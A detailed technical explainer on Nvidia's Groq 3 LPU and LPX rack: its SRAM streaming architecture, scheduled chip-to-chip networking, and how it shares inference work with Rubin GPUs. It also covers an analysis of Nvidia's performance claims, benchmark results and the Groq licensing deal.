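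In its March article on the LPU, Nvidia describes a single flat memory of 500 megabytes. The chip has no caches. The compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chip, decides where in this memory to put the weights, the intermediate results and any KV cache. At 150 terabytes per second, the chip can read its whole memory in 3.3 microseconds. A Rubin GPU needs 15 milliseconds to read its 288 gigabytes of HBM at the November bandwidth.

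The 31-billion-weight model from the earlier examples, at one byte per weight, fills 62 LPUs. They all read at the same time, so reading the weights for one token takes 3.3 microseconds, compared with 1.6 milliseconds on a single Rubin GPU. The LPUs also have to exchange data, and Erdil's four exchanges per layer come to 240 for a model with 60 layers. Data takes 350 nanoseconds to get from one LPU to another, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on Nvidia's talk at that August conference. Even if each exchange needed only one such hop, 240 exchanges would take 84 microseconds, 25 times as long as reading the weights. The speed of the rack therefore depends mostly on how quickly its chips can pass small pieces of data to one another.

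### A conveyor belt for vectors

Groq published the design six years before the LPX, under the name "tensor streaming processor". Abts, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Think Fast*, start from the usual layout of a processor with many cores, in which every core has its own control logic, arithmetic units, memory and network connection. They took the cores apart and grouped the pieces by function, so that the chip consists of vertical strips that each do one kind of work. Groq 3 has the same main blocks:

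| Block | Work |
|---|---|
| Matrix (MXM) | Multiplies vectors by weights and adds up the products |
| Vector (VXM) | Treats each number separately, for example to add, convert formats or apply an activation function |
| Switch (SXM) | Rearranges the numbers in a vector or swaps rows and columns |
| Memory (MEM) | Holds the data in SRAM and supplies it to the other blocks |

All the blocks work on 320-byte vectors, which hold 320 numbers at 8-bit precision. The vectors move sideways across the strips, one position per clock cycle. Abts and colleagues compare them to goods on a conveyor belt, with the strips as workers beside it. To add two lists of numbers, an ordinary processor loads a number from each into its registers, adds them, stores the sum and repeats the process for the next pair. On the Groq chip, two memory strips send out the lists, the vector block adds them as they pass, and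 another memory strip stores the result. The output of a multiplication can also go to an activation function without first being written to memory.

The belt moves at a fixed rate, so the compiler can calculate arrival times by subtraction. Data ten positions away, for example, arrives in ten cycles. The compiler then inserts wait instructions so that every operation starts in the cycle when its inputs arrive. The hardware does little scheduling while the program runs, and the control units take up less than 3 percent of the 2020 chip.

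The matrix block does most of the arithmetic. In the 2020 chip, it had four grids of 320 by 320 multipliers, or 409,600 in total, and each did one multiplication and one addition per cycle. In a December article, Nvidia (2026) gave Groq 3's clock speed as 1.5 gigahertz. At that speed, 409,600 multipliers would perform 1.23 quadrillion operations per second, which is close to the 1.2 petaflops Nvidia lists for the chip in 8-bit precision. The new chip therefore seems to have the same number of multipliers as the old one. Its clock is faster (the first chip ran at 900 megahertz), and its memory has grown from 231 megabytes to 500. *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026), an independent analyst's article in More Than Moore, also describes the architecture as much the same and is lukewarm about the extra memory.

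Groq's first published test used ResNet-50, a model that classifies images. Processing one image at a time, the chip took less than 49 microseconds per image and handled 20,400 images per second. Groq said this was four times the speed of other modern accelerators. ResNet-50 has only about 25 million weights, so it fits on one chip. For language models, Groq had to make the same scheduling work across many chips.

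### One timetable for hundreds of chips

On most systems, before data moves between chips, one chip requests the data, another confirms that it is ready, and the hardware determines which transfer goes first if two need the same link. This delay hardly matters with large batches, but Nvidia explained in August that with a single user, the pieces of data are so small that the delay makes up much of the transfer time. On one of the LPU's links, a 320-byte vector takes only 23 nanoseconds to transmit.

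*A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning* (Abts, Kimmell and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that avoids the negotiation by planning the network traffic together with the arithmetic. After dividing a model among the chips, the compiler works out what data has to go where and assigns a link and a clock cycle to every transfer before the program starts. The sender puts the vector on the link in that cycle, and the receiver uses it in the cycle when it arrives.

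In one example, chips A and B both have data for chip D, and A's data can go through B or chip C. In a conventional network, A may send its data through B, run into congestion and only then switch to C. The compiler can route A's data through C from the start. Packets need no destination address, so overhead is only 2.5 percent. The network also needs no separate switches, because every chip can forward data for the others.

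Such a timetable works only if the chips agree on the time. Each has its own clock, and no two clocks run at exactly the same rate. In the 2022 design, the chips keep step as follows:

1. Each chip has a counter that restarts about every 250 cycles. To measure the delay of a link, a chip sends its counter value to its neighbor, which sends it straight back. Groq did this 100,000 times on seven links, and the delay always came out between 209 and 228 cycles.
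2. In each pair of neighbors, one chip serves as the reference and keeps sending its counter value. The other adds the known delay, compares the sum with its own counter and adjusts that counter in small steps.
3. A tree of such pairs passes the reference time on to every chip.
4. The chips use a restart of the counter as their common starting signal for a program.
5. During long programs, all chips pause at scheduled points. Each pauses for slightly more or fewer cycles, depending on how far its clock has drifted since the last pause.

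In its March article, Nvidia describes a protocol of this kind for Groq 3, with drift correction in hardware and periodic synchronization in software.

Groq's links send extra bits with the data so that the receiver can repair small transmission errors. Many networks resend damaged data instead, but here the second copy would miss its scheduled time. If the receiver can't repair the data, the system has to run the whole inference again, on spare hardware if the fault persists.

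A fixed timetable also makes power draw predictable. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), another report from Hot Chips, describes how the LPX can signal its regulators to supply current shortly before the chips need it, which reduces voltage drops by 60 percent. The compiler can also spread work across the chip so that no part overheats. On December 2, Nvidia proposed using the LPX for quantum error correction, where a conventional computer has about 10 microseconds to work out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. In Nvidia's tests on one common type of error-correcting code, LPUs identified errors more than ten times as fast as PyMatching, a program that runs on CPUs.

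### From one chip to the rack

In March, the LPX had 32 trays with eight LPUs each. Nvidia later doubled the size of the trays. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* describes the new version in August, and Nvidia's December article has 16 trays with 16 LPUs each. Within a tray, every LPU has a direct link to every other. Connectors at the back join the trays through a copper backplane. Since the rack still has 256 chips, Nvidia's March totals still apply, and most of them follow from the figures for one chip:

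| | One LPU | Multiplied by 256 | Nvidia's figure for the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 500 MB | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| SRAM bandwidth | 150 TB/s | 38.4 PB/s | 40 PB/s |
| 8-bit compute | 1.2 petaflops | 307 petaflops | 315 petaflops |
| Bandwidth between chips | 2.5 TB/s | 640 TB/s | 640 TB/s |

The 315-petaflop figure is based on the unrounded 1.23 petaflops per chip. For SRAM bandwidth, Nvidia either rounded up by 4 percent or used a per-chip figure slightly above 150.

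Each LPU has 96 links that carry 112 gigabits per second in each direction. This comes to 1.34 terabytes per second each way, or 2.7 in total, rather than 2.5. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026) does the same calculation for the eight-chip tray, leaving out the 32 links that lead to other racks, and gets 20.6 terabytes per second, which Nvidia gives as 20. Thirty-two such trays make 640 terabytes per second. This total counts both directions and every link in the rack, so each chip has only a small part of it.

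The rack also has 12 terabytes of ordinary DDR5 memory. In the March version, each tray had up to 256 gigabytes attached to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, and up to 128 gigabytes attached to the tray's CPU. Across 32 trays, the maximum is 12.3 terabytes.

Compared with a Vera Rubin NVL72, the LPX has 27 times the memory bandwidth and a quarter of the 8-bit compute. Its 128 gigabytes of SRAM are less than half the HBM on a single Rubin GPU.

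### Fitting a model into SRAM

At one byte per weight, an LPU holds 500 million weights. A 31-billion-weight model therefore needs at least 62 chips, or about a quarter of a rack. A trillion-weight model needs at least 2,000 chips, or just under eight racks. These minimums leave no room for intermediate results, instructions or KV caches.

It helps only a little to put just the feed-forward part on the LPX and leave attention to the GPUs, as Nvidia suggests for large models. StorageReview found that the FFN holds 95 to 99 percent of the weights in popular open MoE models, far more than the two-thirds that Patel and Singh give for a typical layer. With its counts of FFN weights, the minimums at one byte each are:

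| Model | FFN weights | LPUs | LPX racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 115 billion | 230 | 1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 225 billion | 450 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 669 billion | 1,339 | 6 |
| GLM-5 | 738 billion | 1,477 | 6 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.02 trillion | 2,040 | 8 |

StorageReview estimates that DeepSeek R1 would need "roughly five" racks, but the exact figure is 5.2, so it would need a sixth. Kimi K2 would leave eight of the 2,048 chips in its racks free. Nvidia's own projections use a 2-trillion-weight model, whose weights alone would take up 16 racks.

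Storing each weight in four bits (half a byte) would halve all these numbers. But according to More Than Moore's description of the roadmap, Nvidia plans to add support for the 4-bit format NVFP4 only with the next Groq chip, the LP35. Groq 3 might still be able to store weights in four bits and convert them just before multiplying.

One of the two main ways to divide a model among LPUs is a pipeline, in which each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next group. Only these intermediate results move between groups, and they are small compared with the weights. A pipeline can fit a large model, but it doesn't produce a single token any faster, because only one group can work on that token at a time. The operator needs more users to keep the other groups busy.

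Tensor parallelism generates each token faster by splitting each weight matrix across many chips, which work on the same layer at once. If the compiler splits the matrix by columns, each chip calculates some of the outputs, and the system joins them. If it splits by rows, each chip calculates a partial sum for every output, and the chips add these up. The timetable helps when the chips exchange these results. An LPU can also send each vector of 320 results as soon as it is ready, while calculating the next ones.

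A model that needs several racks would probably use tensor parallelism inside each rack and a pipeline from one rack to the next. The hardware seems suited to this, since only about 4 percent of the rack's links lead to neighboring racks.

### What the slower memory is for

In March, StorageReview called the purpose of the FPGA and its DRAM one of the "big lingering questions". Nvidia's product page says only that the DDR5 is "for large models and workloads". The DDR5 is too slow to replace the SRAM. *Nvidia Inference* (2026), an analysis published shortly after the launch, gives this kind of memory a bandwidth of 200 to 400 gigabytes per second. If each of the 32 trays reaches the higher figure, the rack reads 12.8 terabytes per second from DDR5, about a three-thousandth of its SRAM bandwidth. At that rate, the 31-billion-weight model would need 2.4 milliseconds per token, longer than on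 one Rubin GPU.

The same analysis suggests using the DDR5 memory for recent context and for draft models. At 12.8 terabytes per second, the rack could in theory refill its entire SRAM in 10 milliseconds, so an operator could keep many models in DDR5 and swap them in on demand. The actual speed would depend on the connection to the LPUs.

By August, the FPGA's main job was clearer. ServeTheHome describes the FPGA as a bridge connecting the LPUs to GPUs and external KV caches, which do not follow the LPUs' timetable and so can send data at any time.

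### The price of speed

More Than Moore describes lack of memory as the one drawback of Groq's first chip, and in March it doubted that the LPX was meant for trillion-parameter models. Nvidia's answer is to use more LPUs and to store data that grows with use on the GPUs. If the KV cache stays in the GPUs' HBM, the number of LPX racks depends only on the size of the model, not on the length of conversations. This handles long texts, but large models remain a problem. At Hot Chips, Nvidia said the system scales past 1,000 LPUs, but a trillion weights at one byte each require 2,000. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the talk did not address models of that size. Groq's 2022 network design allowed for up to 10,440 chips, so the obstacle is more likely to be cost than the network.

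The rack is poorly suited to large batches. By Erdil's formula, an LPU's arithmetic takes as long as its reads once the batch reaches about four users, compared with 400 on a Rubin GPU. The formula omits delays between chips, which make somewhat larger batches worthwhile in practice. Memory also limits the batch size. The 31-billion-weight model leaves 97 gigabytes of SRAM free in a rack, enough for 19 users at 5 gigabytes of cache each, as in the earlier example. By comparison, 72 Rubin GPUs, each with a copy of the model, could hold about 3,600 users.

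According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia's own curves show that as the LPUs take over more work, each user's output gets faster but total efficiency falls. Nvidia therefore recommends GPUs alone for work where nobody is waiting. Huang told the GTC audience that Groq chips could make up as much as 25 percent of an installation. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared Groq hardware with GPUs and several other accelerators, and similarly found that the best choice varied with batch size, text length and model size.

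Training needs far more memory than inference, though Groq's 2022 paper presents the system as suitable for both. In a common setup, with the Adam optimizer and a mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, the weights, gradients and optimizer data take up about 16 bytes per weight. For 31 billion weights, this is 496 gigabytes, which would fill nearly four LPX racks before the model processed any training data. Nvidia leaves training to the NVL72, where two Rubin GPUs could hold the same 496 gigabytes.

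The dependence on the compiler is harder to quantify. WikiChip's *Groq Tensor Streaming Processor Delivers 1 PetaOPS of Compute* reports that Groq developed the compiler before the hardware. An LPU's compiler has to get every cycle right in advance, for each model and each way of dividing it, whereas a badly timed instruction on a GPU waits for its data. Nvidia has added the LPU to CUDA, the software platform on which developers program its GPUs, and plans to work closely with the first large customers. In September, the analyst Peddie wrote in *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* that larger deployments would still have to show, among other things, the range of models supported.

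MoE models make this especially difficult because the router picks the experts for each token while the model is running, after the compiler has fixed the schedule. The 2020 chip had an instruction that could help, which reads from whatever addresses arrive on the belt. The program can therefore fetch different weights each time without changing when it fetches them. But if the experts are on different chips, the compiler must also reserve time for tokens that may never arrive. Nvidia's Hot Chips talk covered such "static scheduling of dynamic workloads", but the speed tests Nvidia published that week all used Gemma 4 31B, which has no router.

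## How GPUs and Groq chips share the work of generating a token

Press reports often describe the LPX as the second half of a simple handover: Rubin GPUs read the prompt, and Groq chips write the answer. StorageReview described it this way in August. The description fits one of three set-ups that Nvidia listed that month:

| Set-up | Work of the Rubin GPUs | Work of the LPUs | What crosses between the racks |
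|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill-decode disaggregation | Prefill | All of decode | The KV cache, once per turn |
| Attention-FFN disaggregation (AFD) | Prefill and attention | The feed-forward part of each layer | Intermediate results, many times per token |
| Speculative decoding | Prefill and checking drafts | A small draft model | Draft tokens and corrections |

LPUs can handle all of decode only if the weights and the KV cache both fit in SRAM. For the largest models, Nvidia promotes AFD, which it described in August as having GPUs and LPUs "jointly compute every layer".

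### One request through both racks

*Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) explains that AFD can put the growing KV caches and the fixed FFN weights on different hardware because they make different demands on memory. The caches suit the GPUs' large HBM, and the weights suit the LPUs' small, fast SRAM.

Nvidia's serving software, Dynamo, coordinates the two racks. In the process that Nvidia described in March, a request goes through these steps:

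1. Dynamo sends the prompt to a group of GPUs, taking into account which ones already hold a cache for part of the text. The GPUs do the prefill and keep the KV cache.
2. To produce the next token, the GPUs compute attention for the first layer over the whole cache.
3. They send the result, a list of several thousand numbers per user, to the LPX. The rack's FPGAs pass it to the LPUs.
4. The LPUs run the feed-forward part of the layer. In an MoE model, these are the experts chosen for that token.
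5. The LPUs send their result back, and the GPUs start on the attention of the next layer.
6. After the last layer, the server has its token, and the loop starts again.

Dynamo also sorts requests by how quickly the customer needs an answer, so that interactive sessions don't get stuck in long queues.

### Twenty-one microseconds per crossing

At 400 tokens per second, there are 2.5 milliseconds to generate each token. A model with 60 layers and two crossings per layer needs 120 crossings per token, which leaves under 21 microseconds for each crossing, even if computing took no time. *Should You Split Decode?* (Hadidi, 2026) counts 116 crossings for DeepSeek-V3, so the example is realistic.

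The fixed delay of each crossing adds much more time than sending the data. DeepSeek-V3's 7,168 numbers, at one byte each, take 0.14 microseconds to send over a 400-gigabit Ethernet link like the one on each LPX tray. Hadidi assumes a delay of 4 microseconds per hop between racks and also tests 8. At 4 microseconds, 120 crossings take 0.48 milliseconds, or 19 percent of the budget, and at 8 they take 38 percent. Nvidia writes on its product page that the connection to the NVL72 reduces latency "to near zero", but gives no number.

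Attention can take even longer. A cache as compact as DeepSeek-V3's uses about 35 kilobytes per token. At that size, a 400,000-token text takes up 14 gigabytes, which one Rubin GPU reads in 0.73 milliseconds. In Hadidi's most cache-heavy model, the same text takes up 83 gigabytes. One GPU would need 4.3 milliseconds to read that, so several GPUs would have to share the cache.

Some models may need fewer crossings. In August, Nvidia specified one exchange "per full-attention layer". Its projections use an enlarged version of OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, in which every other layer attends only to the last 128 tokens. The caches of those layers are tiny, so the LPUs could presumably hold them and run the layers without the GPUs. This would halve the number of crossings and allow 42 microseconds for each.

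While the LPUs work on a layer, the GPUs have nothing to do for that user. According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia therefore divides the users into microbatches and alternates between them. Hadidi gives the time per token as

$$T = L \cdot \max\big(M \cdot \max(t_A, t_D, t_F, t_C),\ \ t_A + t_D + t_F + t_C\big)$$

where *L* is the number of layers and *M* the number of microbatches. The four times are for one microbatch in one layer: attention, the transfer to the LPUs, the FFN and the transfer back. The first term applies when the busiest stage sets the pace, because it has to handle all *M* microbatches. The second is the time of one round trip.

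Suppose each microbatch has one user per GPU with the 14-gigabyte cache. Attention then takes 12 microseconds per layer. With 4 microseconds for each crossing and 6 for the FFN (an assumed figure), a round trip takes 26 microseconds, and a 60-layer model behaves like this:

| Microbatches | Time per layer | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second per GPU | Time the GPU is busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
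| 1 | 26 µs | 640 | 640 | 46% |
| 2 | 26 µs | 640 | 1,280 | 92% |
| 3 | 36 µs | 460 | 1,390 | 100% |
| 4 | 48 µs | 350 | 1,390 | 100% |

Adding a second microbatch doubles total output without slowing any user, but a fourth adds no output and slows everyone down. Adding microbatches can't raise a user's speed above 640 tokens per second, because each token still has to make 60 round trips.

Conversations also differ in length, so attention takes longer for some microbatches than for others. *Analytical Provisioning for Attention-FFN Disaggregated LLM Serving under Stochastic Workloads* (2026) describes how this leaves one side waiting for the other. The operator has to choose the ratio of attention machines to FFN machines in advance, even though the mix of lengths keeps changing.

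### Does the split pay?

Companies used AFD before Nvidia had Groq chips. Two examples from 2025, ByteDance's serving system MegaScale-Infer and the Chinese company StepFun's model Step-3, run the two parts on separate groups of GPUs. ByteDance has reported using AFD on nearly 10,000 GPUs, according to Hadidi. One advantage is that a shared group of FFN machines can batch together tokens from many attention machines.

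Whether AFD improves efficiency depends on the comparison. FastAFD produced 1.35 to 1.45 times as many tokens per GPU as an ordinary server. Hadidi's hardware model gives similar ratios, 1.37 and 1.47, for the same configurations. But when Hadidi used the model to find the best configuration of each design with the same number of GPUs, AFD's predicted throughput was 6 percent lower than the ordinary design's.

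Hadidi then compared the designs on four possible future models, with a power budget of 128 kilowatts and a choice of several kinds of chip. Both designs separated prefill from decode, and AFD also split decode into attention and FFN work. AFD had no robust advantage. Its largest lead, 8 percent, came from having room for eleven prefill units instead of ten. In another case, faster FFN chips saved time equal to 18 percent of a decode step, but the step took as long as before because attention determined its length. This could also happen with the LPX, particularly on long texts.

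These results say little about Rubin GPUs paired with LPUs, because Groq chips didn't fit into the budget. Hadidi estimates 3 kilowatts for a tray of eight LPUs. At one byte per weight, even the smallest of the four models, with 737 billion weights, would need about 550 kilowatts of them. The main comparison also required only 20 tokens per second per user, and the strictest target was 100. (Hadidi has worked for d-Matrix, which makes competing inference chips, but wrote the paper independently.)

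Forys, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Disaggregation Pay?*, simulated a four-way split that separates attention from the FFN in both prefill and decode. This split beat plain prefill-decode disaggregation only when the simulator could give attention and the FFN different kinds of hardware. Rubin and Groq 3 easily meet that condition. But the SRAM chips in the simulation had at most 10 terabytes per second of bandwidth, a fifteenth of Groq 3's, so this study doesn't settle the question for Nvidia's pairing either.

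### Drafts from the LPX

Speculative decoding needs far less traffic between the racks. A small draft model on the LPX generates the next few tokens, and the large model on the GPUs checks them all in one pass, much as it processes a prompt during prefill. The large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own token, and the LPX continues from there. With the usual acceptance rule, the answer is statistically the same as if the large model had generated it alone. Each rack keeps the KV cache for its own model.

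If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability *a*, independently of the others, a pass over *k* drafted tokens yields on average

$$\frac{1 - a^{k+1}}{1 - a}$$

tokens. With four drafted tokens and an 80 percent chance of acceptance, that is 3.4 tokens per pass instead of one.

Time spent drafting reduces this gain, and the LPX shortens that time. Suppose the large model takes 5 milliseconds per pass, so it generates 200 tokens per second without drafts. A 31-billion-weight draft model on one Rubin GPU runs at no more than 620 tokens per second. At that speed it drafts four tokens in 6.5 milliseconds, and the two models together generate about 290 tokens per second. An LPX that drafts at 3,400 tokens per second needs 1.2 milliseconds, which raises the combined speed to about 540. A smaller draft model would narrow the gap because the GPU could run it faster, but its guesses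 would probably be worse.

A draft model of this size takes up a quarter of an LPX rack, whereas the weights of a 2-trillion-weight model take up 16 racks at one byte per weight. Drafting is therefore the cheaper way for an operator to try Groq chips with a very large model, but the GPUs still have to read the large model's weights for every pass, which AFD mostly avoids.

### Thirty-five times what?

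Nvidia's claim of up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB200 NVL72 is for AFD. In its March article on the LPX, Nvidia bases the figure on an MoE model with 2 trillion weights, 400,000 tokens of input and a speed of 400 tokens per second per user. Buck had cited a smaller model and a higher speed to journalists. On the product page, Nvidia describes the 400,000 tokens as already stored in the KV cache, so the figure seems to leave out the work of processing them the first time.

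Nvidia labels the figure "Projected performance subject to change" on its product page, and in August it still called its chart for a 2-trillion-weight model, the hypothetical enlargement of gpt-oss 120B, a projection.

The ratio depends strongly on the chosen speed, as a rough calculation shows. At half a byte per weight, the model's weights occupy one terabyte. If the batch is large enough to use every expert, a rack must read all of them once per decode step. At 400 tokens per second per user, this uses 400 of the GB200 rack's 576 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, leaving 176 for reading KV caches. Since each output token requires one read of one user's cache, total output is proportional to the remaining bandwidth.

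A Vera Rubin NVL72 has 1,400 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, according to Nvidia's November figure, and uses the same 400 terabytes per second to read weights. If LPUs hold the FFN weights, the GPUs have nearly all of their bandwidth left for caches.

| Tokens per second per user | GB200, TB/s left for caches | Rubin alone, TB/s left | Rubin with LPX, TB/s left | Rubin alone vs GB200 | Rubin with LPX vs GB200 |
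|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 476 | 1,300 | 1,400 | 2.7x | 2.9x |
| 200 | 376 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 3.2x | 3.7x |
| 400 | 176 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 5.7x | 8x |
| 500 | 76 | 900 | 1,400 | 12x | 18x |
| 550 | 26 | 850 | 1,400 | 33x | 54x |

The hardware is the same in every row. The ratio passes 35 shortly before the GB200 reaches its limit, and the ratio becomes infinite at that limit.

The table leaves out the delays when chips exchange data, which bring the limit closer. If these delays took 0.6 milliseconds per step on both GPU racks, Rubin alone would have 18 times the GB200's output at 400 tokens per second, instead of 5.7 times. Rubin's lead would narrow with very few users, because a rack then doesn't need every expert at every step and the GB200's output would fall less steeply near the limit. The ratios are per GPU rack and would be lower per megawatt, because a Rubin rack draws more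 power than a GB200 rack and the LPX racks need power too.

A figure of 35 is therefore plausible at 400 tokens per second, but much of it reflects the GB200's low throughput at that speed. Nvidia has also claimed a similar ratio without Groq chips. In August, StorageReview reported the company's claim that the Vera Rubin NVL72 delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300, which is newer than the GB200, on a coding workload with 140,000 tokens of context. That lead also grew as the speed per user increased.

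The LPX's own contribution is smaller. At 400 tokens per second, it raises the bandwidth left for caches by 40 percent. If Groq chips drew a quarter of the power, near the upper end of what Huang suggested, the gain per megawatt would fall to 5 percent, and GPUs alone would do better below about 350 tokens per second. At 800 tokens per second, the combination would do 75 percent better than GPUs alone. Accounting for communication between GPUs would improve the LPX's result, while accounting for communication between the racks would worsen it, so the break-even point could be well above or below 350 tokens per second.

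Keeping the LPX's share of the power that low also requires a large installation. Hadidi estimates that 16 LPX racks draw about 1.5 megawatts. The operator would need about 26 NVL72 racks beside them for that to be a quarter of the total.

### 3,400 tokens per second on Gemma 4

On August 24, Nvidia (2026) announced the first outside test of an LPX. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 output tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of context and 3,382 with 10,000, so the longer context didn't slow the system down. Nvidia called the 100,000-token result the fastest ever recorded for the model and four times as fast as the nearest alternative platform. Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026) identifies the runner-up as Cerebras, another maker of chips with large amounts of SRAM, at 882 tokens per second.

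StorageReview urged caution about the comparison. The LPX result came from a private, pre-release service measured on August 21, while the competing results came from live public services. According to Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm tests services every six hours and under concurrent load. Public services are also serving their own customers during those tests. Nvidia ran the LPX in its own data center and could configure it for this one model. Some of the fourfold lead may disappear once paying customers share the rack, though traffic alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

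Nvidia doesn't say whether GPUs took part in the test. It attributes the speed to spreading both the weights and the KV cache across the rack's SRAM, which suggests that the LPUs did all of the decoding, as in the press accounts. If so, the test didn't use AFD.

The system may have used speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them. On SPEED-Bench, a set of coding tasks that Nvidia ran itself, the same system reached a median of 4,767 tokens per second, and a fifth of the tasks ran at more than 5,500. A chip with a fixed schedule should take the same time for every pass, whatever the text. Speculative decoding would explain the variation, because each pass produces more tokens when the code is easier to guess.

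At Hot Chips, Nvidia said one rack can decode 11,000 tokens per second on Gemma 4, according to ServeTheHome. If this is the total for all users, a rack can serve about three people at once at the speed Artificial Analysis measured.

The test shows that the LPUs' timetable works for a real language model with a long text, but it shows much less about models with a trillion weights or more. Unlike Gemma 4 31B, these larger models need several racks and usually a router, and with AFD their tokens would have to cross to the GPUs and back in many layers. At 3,431 tokens per second, the LPX took 0.29 milliseconds per token. The 120 crossings in the earlier example would alone take 0.48 milliseconds, so AFD could not reach that speed without faster links, fewer crossings or drafts.

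No published measurement fills this gap. Hadidi looked for tests of AFD to check the November study's model against and found none that paired two of the chip types the model covers.

Nvidia (2026) next reported results for a different use. On December 1, it said that the LPX runs "decision models" up to 20 times as fast as hardware setups common in the cybersecurity industry. These models read a message or a tool call from an agent and return a single verdict, such as whether it is safe, with probabilities. An agent's session may need tens or hundreds of these checks, so even short delays add up. But decision models don't write long answers token by token, and Nvidia compared the LPX with the security industry's usual hardware, not with a Vera Rubin NVL72.

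## Nvidia's turn to inference chips: the Groq licence and Samsung's manufacturing

In his GTC keynote, Jensen Huang told customers that Nvidia's GPUs are a safe purchase because they run every kind of AI model, in both training and inference, and so stay useful for years. He also introduced a chip that only does inference.

Huang began by saying that demand had reached an "inference inflection". According to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026), he traced it from ChatGPT to OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, and then to Claude Code, which reads files, runs programs and revises its own work. Each uses more tokens per task than the one before. Huang estimated that the computation needed had grown 10,000-fold in two years and usage 100-fold, and multiplied the two to get a millionfold increase in demand. He cited no data for this and described it as "the feeling that we all have".

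Huang's argument for a different chip is about speed; more demand alone would be a reason to sell more GPUs. High throughput requires a lot of arithmetic, fast output for a single user requires a lot of memory bandwidth, and a chip has limited area for both. Huang said the NVL72 "runs out of steam" if a service has to deliver 1,000 tokens per second instead of 400.

For very large models, a rough calculation supports Huang. At half a byte per weight, the NVL72 reads the 2-trillion-weight model from Nvidia's projections in 0.7 milliseconds. If the exchanges between GPUs take another 0.6 milliseconds, as in the earlier example, no user gets more than about 760 tokens per second. Reading the KV caches lowers that further. Speculative decoding could still lift the NVL72 past 1,000 tokens per second, so Huang's claim that it "simply can't get there" is too strong.

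### Faster rivals

Other companies were already selling fast inference. Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) names Cerebras as the only close equivalent to the LPX and notes that Cerebras had signed a deal with Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in the week of GTC. By August, AMD was also working with Cerebras, according to the Korean news report *엔비디아, '삼성 생산' 추론칩 '그록3' 양산 돌입…네비우스 첫 고객* (권, 2026). AWS and AMD both have their own AI chips, so Nvidia was not alone in looking for a partner with SRAM chips.

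Google's TPUs compete more broadly because they handle training as well. Their links also had much shorter delays than Blackwell's, which helps when serving each user at high speed.

The most direct sign of pressure on Nvidia came from OpenAI, one of the largest buyers of AI computing. In a letter to Huang, US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) cite a Reuters report that OpenAI was dissatisfied with some Nvidia chips and considered using Groq's for certain inference tasks. OpenAI's talks with Groq ended after Nvidia made its own deal with Groq. OpenAI later agreed to buy three gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia.

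This doesn't prove that Nvidia wanted Groq in order to keep OpenAI, and Reuters relied on unnamed sources. Nvidia's stated reason is technical. Ian Buck told CRN and other journalists that GPUs suit AI systems sold in volume, while LPUs are "optimized strictly for that extreme low-latency token generation". The two motives are compatible, because a technical limit becomes a commercial problem once it leads a large customer to look elsewhere.

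### What became of Rubin CPX

Nvidia had already announced a different inference chip in September 2025: Rubin CPX, a GPU for prefill, due by the end of 2026. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025), in *Another Giant Leap*, describe it as a single-die chip with a lot of compute and comparatively little memory bandwidth, which is enough for prefill. According to Lockwood's notes on a personal website, it had 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, the memory used in graphics cards, instead of HBM. Nvidia gave its speed as 30 petaflops in NVFP4, which Lockwood assumes is a sparse figure.

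Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) reported that the chip was missing from Huang's speech and slides. When CRN asked about it, an Nvidia spokesperson said that adding the LPX to speed up decode was "where we're focused right now". Lockwood lists CPX as canceled. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs*, calls it delayed and says it may return with the Feynman generation in 2028. Nvidia's statement best fits "on hold", with no new date.

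The LPX replaced CPX in Nvidia's plans, but CPX was for prefill and the LPU is for decode. ServeTheHome, however, described both as decode chips. Without CPX, ordinary Rubin GPUs do the prefill, and their expensive HBM is much faster than that work requires. Nvidia gave up a way to make prefill cheaper and gained a way to make decode faster, which was probably more urgent if rivals were winning customers with speed.

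### A license and a team

On December 24, 2025, CNBC reported that Nvidia was buying Groq for $20 billion. Groq soon published a statement with different terms. Nvidia would receive a non-exclusive license to Groq's inference technology, and Groq's founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other employees would move to Nvidia. Groq would remain an independent company under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and keep GroqCloud, its service for running models for customers.

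A source told AFP that no sale had taken place, and Nvidia said the same in TechCrunch's *Nvidia to license AI chip challenger Groq’s tech and hire its CEO* (2025). Many later accounts get this wrong. TrendForce (2026), for example, describes Groq as "acquired by NVIDIA last year for $20 billion". Huang said at GTC that Nvidia had acquired the team and licensed the technology. Ross is now Nvidia's chief software architect, according to w.media's *Nvidia licenses Groq’s tech for AI inference in US$ 20 billion deal* (2026).

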